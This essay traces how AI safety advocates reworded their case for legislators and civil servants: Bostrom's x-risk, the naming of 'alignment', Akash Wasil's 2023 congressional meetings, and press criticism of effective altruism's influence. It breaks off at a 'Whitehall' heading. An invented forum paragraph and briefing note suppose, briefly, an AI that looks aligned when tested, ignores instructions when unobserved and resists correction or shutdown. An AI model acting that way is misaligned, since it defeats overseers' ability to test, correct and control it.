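# How AI safety advocates changed their language for legislators and civil servants

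## The vocabulary of the forums and the reader in government

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public to guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Much of their vocabulary comes from two overlapping movements. The rationalist community grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and focused on reasoning well and, from early on, on the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA) aims to do the most good per unit of effort, and its funders paid for much of the policy work on AI safety. For more than a decade, people in both movements wrote mainly for one another.

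That changed in 2023. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had drawn politicians' attention to AI, and advocates began taking their case to legislators and officials. They often replaced "x-risk" and "misalignment" with "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and "loss of control" (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system). They wrote memos, one-page handouts and draft bills instead of essays. Some advocates kept saying "extinction" to any legislator or official who would meet them.

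### Where the words come from

"X-risk" is short for "existential risk", a term that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six boxes by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He marked the global, terminal box with an X and reserved that box for outcomes that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

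The definition covers extinction and also outcomes in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined for good. It rests on subjective probability. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know it could not have done so. His list of candidates included a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. In his example, someone tells it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

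"Alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traced the word to a November 2014 essay in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". In another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone who had asked Russell at an event reported that he denied coining the name. A participant who had been involved in choosing the word recalled that Russell suggested it in 2014 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group close to LessWrong. The institute's drafts still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October of that year and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The group left out "value" so that nobody would think teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Writers in the same circle also disliked "control problem"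 because it sounded adversarial to them. The field had therefore already changed its words with an audience in mind nine years before its advocates began meeting many legislators.

"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It began as forum shorthand, probably in a 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, and reached the newspapers in 2023. Isaac King, writing from inside the community in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), objected that the term covers a dozen different quantities, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance within 80 to 200 years, and the chance given that somebody builds superintelligence. Two people can therefore quote very different numbers without disagreeing about the risk.

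### How forum writers argue

Forum writers set out every step of an argument because they expect strangers to challenge each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, gave another reason in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). People underestimate how much separates what they know from what a listener already accepts, so they begin their explanations too late and sound either mad or condescending. Lobbyists for AI safety later borrowed this point. Forum writers have the space to begin further back, so an essay on AI may start with what it means to have a goal and reach policy several thousand words later, if at all.

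Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a short disclaimer about how confident the writer is, how much work went into the piece and what tests the thesis has passed. King's reads "Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter." *Epistemic status*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes one writer who was "Pretty confident" but admitted to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", and cites another who counted 40 hours of research. It describes the practice as useful because it exposes bias and invites correction, but warns that it may disorient newcomers and that readers often absorb a claim despite the disclaimer. The journalist Ezra Klein was more critical, suggesting that a stated 60 per cent confidence on top of a very aggressive essay may simply make the writer look rational, and so more believable.

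Another term is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011) held that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. With eight billion people alive, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the calculation includes people who might live later, for whom forum writers have used figures as large as 10^35, the same reduction outweighs anything else a government could buy. The conclusion follows from the premises, but an official who has to defend a budget line cannot check the probability or the number of future people, and can see that the same multiplication would justify unlimited spending on any danger that somebody describes as terminal.

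### Who reads, and for how long

The US Congress has 535 voting members, and each runs an office with its own priorities and hierarchy. Members spend only about a quarter of their time on policy, so an advocate usually meets a staffer, an employee who briefs the member and drafts positions and bills. In the House of Representatives, where a personal office has about a third as many staff as one in the Senate, one staffer may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology. Junior legislative staff in the House can spend half to three-quarters of their time on constituents' questions and requests. After the meeting, the staffer sums it up in a few lines of a memo to a more senior colleague, perhaps attaching the one-pager the visitor left behind, a single printed page with a problem, a request and a contact.

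Most of the drafting happens in committees. Committee staff are more senior than the staff in members' own offices, cover fewer subjects and often shape the substance of a bill more than the members do. An advocate has to find the right committee, and many committees deal with AI. The Science Committee in the House and the Commerce Committee in the Senate handle research at the National Science Foundation, while Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate handle export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Funding requires both an authorisation and an appropriation. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed with the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2021, authorised $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years but appropriated none of it. Whether the foundation received the money depended on the appropriations committees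 each year. An advocate who wants Congress to fund AI safety research therefore has to make at least two requests, to different people.

Members introduce many bills with no hope of passage, and in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 about 15 per cent of bills passed and a tenth or fewer became law. But a member can also write to an agency, press its head at a hearing or demand a report. A staffer wants to know which of these things the visitor is asking for, who else has agreed to it and, if it is a bill, what the text would be. She can act on "Ask this question at Thursday's hearing" but not on "Take the risk seriously".

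British civil servants advise ministers mainly through submissions, short documents that set out an issue and recommend a decision, with the recommendation near the top. The minister's private office controls what goes into the red box of evening reading and when, and special advisers, who are political appointees, add their comments. An advocate's essay seldom reaches the minister. At best, an official in the responsible department summarises it in a paragraph of a submission, alongside the views of companies and other departments.

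A backbench member of Parliament (an MP who holds no ministerial post) has a handful of staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems with housing, benefits or visas. The office can use the House of Commons Library's impartial briefings for background. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a backbencher's own bill rarely becomes law without its support. Advocates can therefore usefully ask less of an MP than of a senator. They can ask the MP to table a written question, speak in a debate, sign a letter or raise the matter with the minister.

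### One claim, written twice

Here is an invented forum paragraph about misaligned AI, in the manner of the genre.

> *Epistemic status: fairly confident in the argument, much less in the numbers. I spent about ten hours thinking about this, and two friends who work on alignment read a draft.*
>
> Training selects for whatever behaviour scores well, and lots of goals produce high scores on the training distribution. So by default I'd expect a sufficiently capable system to end up with a goal that merely correlates with the one we wanted, and to notice that correction would get in its way. (A misaligned system that knows it's in a test will look aligned.) I put maybe 15% on this ending in existential catastrophe, conditional on AGI before 2040, but you could talk me into anything from 3% to 40%. Even at 3%, the expected value of better tests swamps that of most other things we could fund.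 I'm not sure what this implies for policy. Pushback is welcome, especially on the second step.

And here is an equally invented briefing note, for a US senator's office.

> AI companies cannot yet confirm that their most capable systems will follow instructions when nobody is checking, and a powerful system that ignores instructions could be hard to correct or shut down. No federal law requires a company to test for this before releasing a model. We ask the Senator to co-sponsor the attached two-page bill, which directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to write a test and requires the largest developers to report their results.

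The note no longer uses "training distribution", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person across most tasks) or "misaligned", but the plain words that replace them are not exact equivalents. "Will follow instructions" is narrower than "aligned". Bostrom's calculating device, for example, did exactly what its user told it to do without being aligned. A staffer who reads the note literally might conclude that obedience is enough.

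The order also changes. The forum post opens with how long its writer thought about the problem, while the note opens with the problem itself. The post then explains the mechanism before the stakes, because its writer wants readers to find any faulty step. The note leaves the mechanism out, so its writer needs an answer ready for a staffer who asks why a system might ignore instructions.

The note still conveys uncertainty, in "cannot yet confirm" and "could", but of a different kind. The forum writer gives a personal estimate, 15 per cent with a wide margin. The note's writer reports a gap in testing, which a law can address and a sceptic in the office can check with a company. However, the office's staff can no longer tell whether their visitor thinks disaster is a remote possibility or close to an even bet.

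The last sentence took the most work, because somebody had to choose an agency, decide which developers to cover, draft the two pages and pick a senator who sits on the Commerce Committee. The forum writer admitted to doing none of this. For a British MP, the same sentence might become a request to table a written question on what tests the government expects a company to run before releasing a model.

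The note does not mention that anyone might die, and its short format does not explain the omission. A clause such as "and some of the scientists who build these systems fear that it could kill everyone" would have fit on the page and needed no glossary. The writer chose not to tell the senator this, perhaps for fear of seeming a crank.

### Words, arguments and policies

The invented note therefore mixes different kinds of change, as real advocates have. Replacing a word leaves the claim and the request the same. For example, an advocate can write "people may be unable to shut the system down" for one consequence of misalignment, while giving the same reasons and supporting the same bill. The claim is the same if both versions would be true in the same circumstances, and many substitutions don't quite meet this test. In US state laws, "catastrophic risk" means harm above a stated number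 of casualties or amount of damage, so it includes disasters far smaller than anything in Bostrom's box.

Changing the argument means making the same request on different grounds. Advocates did this among themselves before they did it for politicians. Replying to King on the EA Forum, under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, one commenter recalled that many people had dismissed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, as "a kind of mathematical blackmail", because it let minuscule probabilities justify infinite resources. According to the commenter, advocates responded by stressing that the probability is not minuscule. This is one participant's memory, and the commenter allowed that people may have honestly raised their estimates as AI progressed. Still, the case for action now relied on a different premise, while the cause and most of its vocabulary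 stayed the same.

Advocates who choose an argument to suit their audience can lose that audience's support if the argument later fails. Suppose an office backs mandatory testing because it fears that chatbots will help terrorists make chemical weapons. If tests then show that the models give no such help, the office no longer has a reason to back testing, although nobody has learned anything about misalignment. An office that had accepted the worry about misalignment would still want the tests.

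Advocates change the policy they propose when they ask for a report to an agency instead of a licence, or for voluntary tests instead of a halt to development. They may do this because a smaller measure can pass, or because they have learned from officials that the larger one would not work. Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives apart. New wording can also hide the change itself, because "oversight of frontier AI" can describe either a reporting requirement or a ban.

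The three kinds of change also affect one another, partly through the committees. An advocate who starts describing misaligned AI as a threat to national security at first changes only the description. But the new description may bring the issue to the Armed Services committees, which oversee the Department of Defense. They can respond to a request with a research programme at the Pentagon, where the Commerce Committee might have placed a duty on companies.

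## Fifty to seventy meetings with congressional staff in 2023

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff about the risks of AI. He worked for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. He faced the same choices as the writer of the invented briefing note, such as whether to tell an office that AI might kill everyone. He described the meetings on LessWrong late that year in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with another forum member. He paraphrases the staff and names none of them.

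### How he got the meetings

Wasil had started working on AI governance at CAIS that March. One of his projects was CAIS's reply to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked which rules or voluntary measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. Wasil was working out what body might oversee frontier AI, and he wanted to know how policymakers would react to his ideas.

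He first consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not raise AI risk. Most told him such meetings seemed important and neglected, and they weren't sure how to go about them. Several encouraged him, but one prominent person told him outright not to go. CAIS approved the trip, but the idea was his. He had little experience of policy, so he read books about Congress and rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, asking them for blunt criticism.

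He then sent a short mass email to staffers who covered technology. He wrote that he was at CAIS, described the organisation in a bullet point or two, and mentioned the reply to NTIA, which gave him an ordinary reason to ask strangers for a meeting. The number of answers impressed him, and he doubted he could have got as many on any other subject.

He met the staffers in their offices or over Zoom. Most were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and legislative director but above interns and fellows. He also met a few legislative directors, and staff introduced him to two members of Congress.

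### "Global security risks from advanced AI"

Wasil usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions or wanted to hear about his work, and most staffers asked him to start. He introduced himself and CAIS, said he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for NTIA and paused for questions.

From the end of May, he could also point to a new CAIS statement. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it, so advocates could attribute the word "extinction" to the people who build the systems. Wasil had helped draft the sentence before he left for Washington, so his meetings did not affect its wording. He had expected little from it, because the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with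 AI risk, had already published an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development. He later judged that his work on the sentence had mattered more than a hundred times as much as many other things he had done.

He said much less about how extinction might happen. Loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) appeared in a longer list of threats but were rarely his main message. He says he did not hide them. When a reader asked for the list, he recalled drawing on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. The overview covered rogue AI as well as dangers that many people find less speculative, such as malicious use and races between developers.

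Wasil had changed the argument as well as the words, because a staffer could agree that AI posed "global security risks" without believing anything about misalignment.

The policy proposals were not scaled back in the same way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* (2023), the organisation supported a licensing system for frontier AI in its reply to NTIA. Such proposals covered only a handful of systems, such as GPT-4, and might have required companies to protect their models against theft and review dangerous research before publishing it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended a licensing agency at a Senate hearing, so staff would not have found Wasil's request outlandish.

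### What staff said and asked for

Wasil had expected staff to laugh at the idea that AI could end the world, but most had no firm opinion. Some said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They asked him what a large language model was, how many companies were building frontier AI, and how to regulate it without stifling innovation or losing to China. They also asked about deepfakes. His impression that staff wanted basic instruction is supported by *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023), in which the law firm Akin reported that 28 Capitol Hill staffers spent three days at an AI workshop at the university as the August recess began.

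Few of the staffers who seemed worried planned to do anything. Many told Wasil they were glad somebody else was thinking about extinction, and did not expect their member of Congress to take it up. Wasil called it "a very EA thing" to hear that something is an existential risk and conclude that one should consider working on it. Forum writers who reason from expected value draw that conclusion almost automatically. The staffers had perhaps a hundred other priorities, and he thought the main effect of his meetings was to move AI risk up their lists.

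In about 10 per cent of offices, or five to seven if each meeting was with a different office, staff said their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. These members were interested in AI in general, and Wasil does not say how many of the possible bills concerned catastrophe. He counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help move a bill. He thought most of the trip's impact came from finding such allies.

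Many staffers wanted Wasil to show them his licensing idea as a short draft bill. He had none, though he later helped draft one for the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group. The discussion under the post suggests why he arrived without one. A reader asked, in some disbelief, what people in AI governance did all day if they did not talk to legislators. Wasil replied that they mostly did research, and that before GPT-4 many had believed they would look crazy if they raised extinction with policymakers. Another commenter said that until recently the field had had very few requests to make of government.

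Wasil thought that most published proposals were still lists of broad ideas such as "licensing". A researcher can recommend something in a paper and then name three to five considerations that might overturn the recommendation. Someone drafting a bill can't include a note on how confident they are, and must say what will happen and which agency will do it, a question many researchers find dull.

If Wasil held the meetings again, he would bring a draft bill, business cards and, from the first day, a printed one-pager, which he had only made halfway through. He would also write a much shorter reply to NTIA than the one he worked on, which ran to more than 20 pages. NTIA received over 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and one of its employees read every comment. Wasil followed up with everyone he had met once the reply was finished, but no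 staffer had a duty to read 20 pages. Alon Torres, another advocate who has briefed congressional offices, leaves behind four pages. Torres writes in *Congressional Briefing Printouts* that they include the extinction statement, polling, incidents of AI misbehaviour and policies that rely on existing national security powers.

### Polite staff and easy offices

Wasil admits he found the meetings hard to judge, because staffers have to be kind and none would have told him he had wasted their time. He put more trust in whether staff introduced him to colleagues, sent him drafts their offices were working on or kept writing to him with questions. These are better evidence because they take a busy person some effort, but he saw them in only a minority of cases.

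Congressional staff can stay polite for a long time without doing anything. In *The people behind the scenes on Capitol Hill*, a writer for the anti-poverty group RESULTS recalls talking to a "polite, but disinterested aide" for two years in the hope of moving one congressman. Wasil's trip lasted only two months. Staff with no interest in AI could ignore his email, so his sample was self-selected. He was also reporting on his own advocacy, in a post that encouraged others to do more of it.

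One commenter, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington from 2018 and said he had done badly, pointed out that the post never mentioned committees or their chairs. He estimated that a fifth of members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and said that the weakest members' offices are the easiest to visit because their staff's job is to make people feel heard. He added that many staffers get their jobs for "skill at pretending that they're listening". He offered no data for these claims and said he did not know how Congress makes AI policy.

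The critic's point about committees is still strong. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, explaining that the chair largely decides which bills a committee discusses and that a bill with no champion among the committee's members usually dies there. But he did not say whether he had met any committee staff, and the ranks he lists belong to members' own offices. The critic agreed with him that Congress was unusually curious at the time and that the relationships were worth more than the exposure to ideas.

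*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments, with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, that tested whether access of this kind changes what legislators do. In the experiment closest to Wasil's meetings, a disabled veteran who had once been a legislative intern briefed randomly chosen legislators in person on veterans' bills. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, and the briefings had no measurable effect on whether they co-sponsored the bills. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about four percentage points. In the other experiments, lobbyists sent emails, and some offices answered with form letters that thanked them and took no position.

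The comparison is loose. The veteran was briefing legislators on existing bills, while Wasil was explaining a new subject to congressional staff, who may be easier to influence while they are still forming a view. The setting may matter too. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022) found that legislators more often gave public support when a lobbyist had met them away from a formal office. But the veteran's 22 meetings out of 24 would have looked like a success in a report like Wasil's, even though they had no effect that the researchers could measure.

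Clicks on emailed links are less likely to reflect politeness than what staff say in meetings. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only introduced the think tank. Expert information raised engagement (clicks, and registration for or attendance at a webinar) by 28 per cent compared with the introduction alone, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more. These results support Wasil's claim that legislators' offices wanted to learn, and suggest they were already curious a year before ChatGPT.

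The experiment measured attention, not support for any policy, and it did not involve extinction. The stories concerned matters such as competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

*Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) collected anonymous surveys of congressional staff about what influences their offices, which the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with those offices, had run since 2004. In 2015, 94 per cent of staff surveyed said that visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. In another of the foundation's surveys, reported in *Congressional Staff Believe Constituents Are More Influential Than Lobbyists*, 46 per cent said that constituents'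 visits would have "a lot" of influence, and 8 per cent said the same of a lobbyist's visit.

Wasil followed some of the staff's advice. The Congressional Management Foundation found that 79 per cent wanted advocacy groups to get to know the legislative assistant who covers their issue, and many of the people he met held that rank. But 91 per cent wanted to know how a bill would affect their district or state, and only 9 per cent often received this information. Wasil was an outsider to most of the offices he visited, and he was warning them about a danger to the whole world.

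These figures also need some caution because the surveys predate the debate about advanced AI, staff have reason to say they listen to voters, and a society of association executives helped pay for the report. Still, the respondents were not answering an advocate in person.

### Directness

Wasil's strongest complaint was that people working on AI safety in Washington discouraged "high-directness advocacy", in which an advocate tries to convey what he actually believes instead of what will appeal to the listener. He accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were fully direct, and that clumsy newcomers could do damage. But the strength of the pressure against directness surprised him, and he believed it had slowed new policy efforts considerably. After the trip he heard rumours that he had acted without consulting anyone. He wished he had written down his reasons and the names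 of the people he had consulted, and sent this to some effective altruists.

The post gives only his side, so readers cannot tell how much of the pressure was sensible caution about an inexperienced lobbyist. His account of the meetings supports part of his complaint, since staff often asked to hear more about extinction and few showed the scepticism that his cautious wording guarded against. His regret about how he handled loss of control is therefore reasonable, but he never tried blunter wording on a comparable group of staff and could not know how they would have reacted.

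The wording of the post itself changed between May 2024 and March 2026. "A very EA thing" became "a very rare thing", and "the DC AI safety community" became "folks working on AI security issues". A question about what a licensing regime would look like became one about a body to oversee frontier AI. The later version also omits the party split of the four committed staffers, the rumours, and a recommendation to donate to the Center for AI Policy. Wasil does not explain the edits in the post. The press had by then criticised effective altruists' influence in Washington, which may have been one reason. Someone who reads only the later version would have trouble seeing that many of the people Wasil describes belonged to one movement.

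A later version of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* also includes a review that Wasil wrote around the end of 2024, when LessWrong members were reassessing posts from 2023. He no longer thought it useful to stress that AI mattered for national or global security, because Washington now accepted this. He advised advocates to explain specific threats, especially misalignment, and to bring draft legislative language or a memo making a specific request of a specific agency.

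Wasil's reason was that officials in Washington usually assume the main threat from a dangerous new technology is an adversary who gets there first, and conclude that the United States must lead. Someone who has heard that AI is a security risk but little about misalignment will naturally reach the same conclusion and want to build faster. Wasil thought this response fails for AI mainly because of misalignment, since a system its own developers cannot control is dangerous whichever country builds it. In 2023 he had put misalignment in the middle of a list.

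He also told advocates to argue from American interests. He argued that officials in Washington judge even an international agreement by what it does for the United States, and that foreign organisations appealing to "humanity" tend to miss this. He wanted advocates to spend less time correcting opponents online and more time writing for a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert whose boss has just asked her to find out what is going on with advanced AI.

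## How policy professionals in Washington and Whitehall described the newcomers

The account of a friendly Washington was Wasil's own. Later that year, policy professionals gave reporters harsher descriptions of the newcomers. Brendan Bordelon of Politico published two long accounts, on 13 October and 30 December 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that the first described a "powerful influence network" pushing the capital to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from rules that would bind tech companies sooner. In December, Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents to 'effective altruism'" had descended on Washington and was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached the technology. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*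 repeated the passage two weeks later.

The people who complained to Bordelon and other reporters objected to the newcomers' money, manner or evidence, and a good reply to one complaint often doesn't answer the others.

### Fellows and their funders

The October article was mostly about salaries. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three chief partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled plans for AI licensing. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science and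 Senate Commerce committees. The fellows were in these offices every day, while Wasil had to email strangers to get a meeting.

The best-known of these programmes is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people in technology policy and places them with a host. According to Lazzaro, a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay the salaries of such fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in 2025 that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

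Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was putting its own staffers into Congress to write the laws that would govern it. His criticism fits Blumenthal's fellow better than it fits Open Philanthropy, but the foundation also had ties to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who had led it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

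Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that rules aimed at frontier models would place costs on companies that already have vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would benefit smaller firms and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would instead give today's leaders the advantage. Both can be right, because a licence required only for the largest systems doesn't affect a start-up until it tries to build one, and then it has to meet a requirement that its rivals met years before.

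The fellows' effect on policy is harder to establish. The Examiner pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. National security hawks want tight export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may well have written the same bill without a fellow, or taken one on because he already cared about the subject. The same uncertainty applies to the earlier work of two other fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

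Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. A source close to the institute, who knew the fellows socially, told the Examiner that some were sceptical of effective altruism and that some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. This answers the charge that the fellows follow orders, but not quite the charge that funding determines which subjects offices have experts on. An overstretched office will gladly take free help, and people who worry about other harms from AI had no comparable funder to provide it.

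Think tanks faced the same accusation. *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, published by VentureBeat in December 2023, repeated Politico's finding that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Politico had also reported that RAND researchers were key influences on the security requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, objected to the "conspiratorial tone". He said that RAND had given research to policymakers for decades, and that the order's provisions on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) had appeared in the White House's voluntary commitments months before his team's report. Nevo was speaking for one small centre, however, and RAND's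 chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive action.

### Manner

Some of the irritation had little to do with money. The economist Robin Hanson, who knows the movement well, told Bordelon that the newcomers' style was altogether different from Washington's. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration". Venkatasubramanian summed up their message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

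Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, resented the idea that the newcomers had discovered the subject. He told VentureBeat in 2024 that many officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He was equally annoyed by people who thought the newcomers were duping officials. Beall took the danger from AI seriously. By 2025 he was president of an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, and at a Washington AI policy conference organised by the research group FAR.AI, he called for "a new alliance" between "acceleration and altruism" that might shape the fate of humanity. His 2024 complaint was about credit and respect, and advocates could have addressed it by asking officials what they already knew.

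The political risk consultancy Eurasia Group had just ranked "ungoverned AI" fourth on its list of the top geopolitical risks for 2024. But its founder, Ian Bremmer, complained that anyone who seriously believes the world might end will see all other dangers as trivial by comparison. Forum writers treat this expected value calculation as a reason to act, but Bremmer saw an argument that leaves no room for any other problem, and an official with other problems can't use it.

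Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, thought neither effective altruism nor its opposite, "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible, was "particularly helpful". He called them a small group's assumptions about what the world is like. His criticism carries some weight because RAND took money from the effective altruism movement. He also insisted that RAND valued diversity of thought and that anybody who tried to push an ideology there would fail.

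### Evidence

Venkatasubramanian's other questions were harder to attribute to a clash of cultures. He asked what the claims about AI taking over were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was. Some effective altruists were exasperated because people in the movement had written at great length about those questions. Others partly agreed with him. One said that the movement's posts assume readers already accept Bostrom's work, and complained that the movement demands measured results from global health charities but had accepted arguments in place of evidence on AI.

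Six members of the House Science Committee raised a similar objection in a letter to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December 2023 (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). The three Democrats and three Republicans included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and considering a grant to RAND, and the members criticised the agency for not announcing a competitive process. They also wrote that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential, because outside experts had seldom criticised them and forced revisions, and that the field disagreed about definitions.

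This letter should have worried advocates more than any other criticism in this period, because members of both parties on the committee that oversees NIST signed it. The members, who did not call the danger imaginary, asked for peer review and open competition. The researchers could provide both, but not by changing their vocabulary.

Another common complaint was that talk of catastrophe crowded out harms that people already suffer, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cyberattacks. Bremmer wanted developers to test how normal use of a model affects social behaviour and children, and had "seen very little of that from the EA movement to date". Dan deBeaubien, who leads AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, worried about how employees use chatbots. He knew of effective altruism but thought it was closer to an ethical AI organisation. His mistake suggests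 that the movement's influence network was perhaps less dominant than Bordelon claimed, at least outside the offices Bordelon had looked at.

Rival companies were also critical. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told VentureBeat that he did not think large language models posed an existential threat. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, saw thoughtful attention to responsible use mixed with "less grounded fear-mongering". Both companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to comply with any rules that legislators wrote out of fear.

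### The appointment at NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported in *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* that staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. The employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

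VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", and no NIST employee objected by name. The only person on the record, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order had given the institute. But he also understood the apprehension, since NIST had always done careful measurement and the government was now asking it to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". On that reading, a scientist could object to the assignment without any opinion about Christiano's philosophy.

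The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the following month. Slashdot relayed the news under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* and now described the staff opposition as rumour. In this case the label brought him bad headlines but did not prevent his appointment.

Anonymity weakens much of the record. At least five of the people whom Politico, VentureBeat and the Examiner quoted or relied on in these stories withheld their names: the biosecurity researcher, a policy expert who told VentureBeat that anyone not looking for effective altruism's influence was "missing the story", the two sources on NIST, and Horizon's defender. Some had good reason, because a critic may need a grant from the funder he is criticising. But Open Philanthropy paid for biosecurity work as well as AI policy, so readers could not tell whether the researcher who complained of infiltration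 was a competitor for its money, a disappointed applicant or neither. Venkatasubramanian, Beall, Posard, Bremmer and the six members of Congress gave their names, and they mostly made narrower complaints.

### Whitehall

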